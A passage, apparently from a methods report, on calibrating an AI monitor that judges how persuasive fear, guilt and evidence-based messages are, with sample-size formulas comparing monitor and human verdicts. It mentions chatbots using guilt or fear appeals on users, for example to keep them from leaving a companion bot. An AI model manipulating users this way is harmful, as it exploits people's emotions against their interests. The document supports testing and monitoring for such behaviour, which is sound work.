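Before using the corrections, the developers should test them on messages outside the sample used to calculate them. Otherwise, they might be correcting for chance differences in that sample.

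Adding 15 points to the prediction for every fear appeal corrects the average, but it doesn't help the monitor predict which fear appeals will work. If the monitor is barely better than chance at that, as the models on ChangeMyView were, the correction will change how many fear appeals it flags without improving its ranking of them. To improve the ranking, the developers would need a better monitor or more information about the audience.

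The developers would also have to repeat the calibration when they change the monitor or its prompt, because both the choice of model and the wording of the prompt greatly affected the results on ChangeMyView.

A new audience is another reason to repeat the comparison with people. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's discount was much larger when measured against federal judges than against law students. A new subject is also a reason, since King reports that manipulation in one domain doesn't predict manipulation in another. So is a new model writing the messages, because it may use kinds of emotional appeal missing from the original sample.

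### How many messages are enough?

Suppose the developers want to know whether the difference between 42% and 27% for fear appeals is real. They decide to use the conventional 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning that a real difference of this size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. If people judge one set of messages and the monitor judges a different set, the approximate number needed in each set is:

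n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.42 and p₂ is 0.27, while 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The formula gives 154 messages per group. A slightly different standard method gives about 156, so the developers would need about 312 messages in total. The ChangeMyView study had only about 60 purely emotional replies.

Having people and the monitor judge the same messages is more efficient. If they judged separate sets, the monitor could look too strict only because its messages happened to be weaker.

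With paired verdicts, only the messages on which people and the monitor disagree contribute to the difference. Let b be the share that persuaded people but that the monitor judged unpersuasive, and c the share for which the opposite happened. The difference is b − c, which is 0.15 here, and the number of messages needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The more often the monitor agrees with people, the smaller b + c is and the fewer messages the developers need.

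| Agreement between people and monitor (kappa) | Messages on which they disagree (b + c) | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than chance) | 46% | 154 |
| 0.15 | 39% | 129 |
| 0.35 | 30% | 97 |
| 0.68 (the most possible with these rates) | 15% | 44 |

Pairing halves the total number of messages even with no agreement beyond chance, because one set of 154 messages replaces two. A kappa of 0.15 is within the range that models reached on ChangeMyView, so about 129 messages is a reasonable guess for a similar task. If the monitor agreed with people less often than chance, more than 154 messages would be needed.

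These figures apply only to showing that the monitor underestimates fear appeals. Showing that it discounts them relative to evidence takes many more messages, because the developers have to compare the monitor's errors on two kinds of message, and each estimate is uncertain. In the invented example, the monitor's predictions are 15 points too low for fear and 5 points too low for evidence, a relative discount of 10 points. If people and the monitor disagree on 39% of messages of each kind, detecting that discount would take about 590 fear appeals and 590 evidence-based messages. Detecting a 5-point discount would take roughly four times as many.

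The calculations are based on one yes-or-no human result per message, such as a delta from a single poster. Having more people read each message would give a better estimate of its effect, but it wouldn't fully replace using more messages, because results from a hundred people reading the same guilt appeal can't show whether guilt appeals generally work.

A developer that can't test every type of appeal could start with the ones most likely to cause harm in its product. These might be appeals to guilt and curiosity when users try to leave a companion chatbot, or appeals to fear in a health chatbot.
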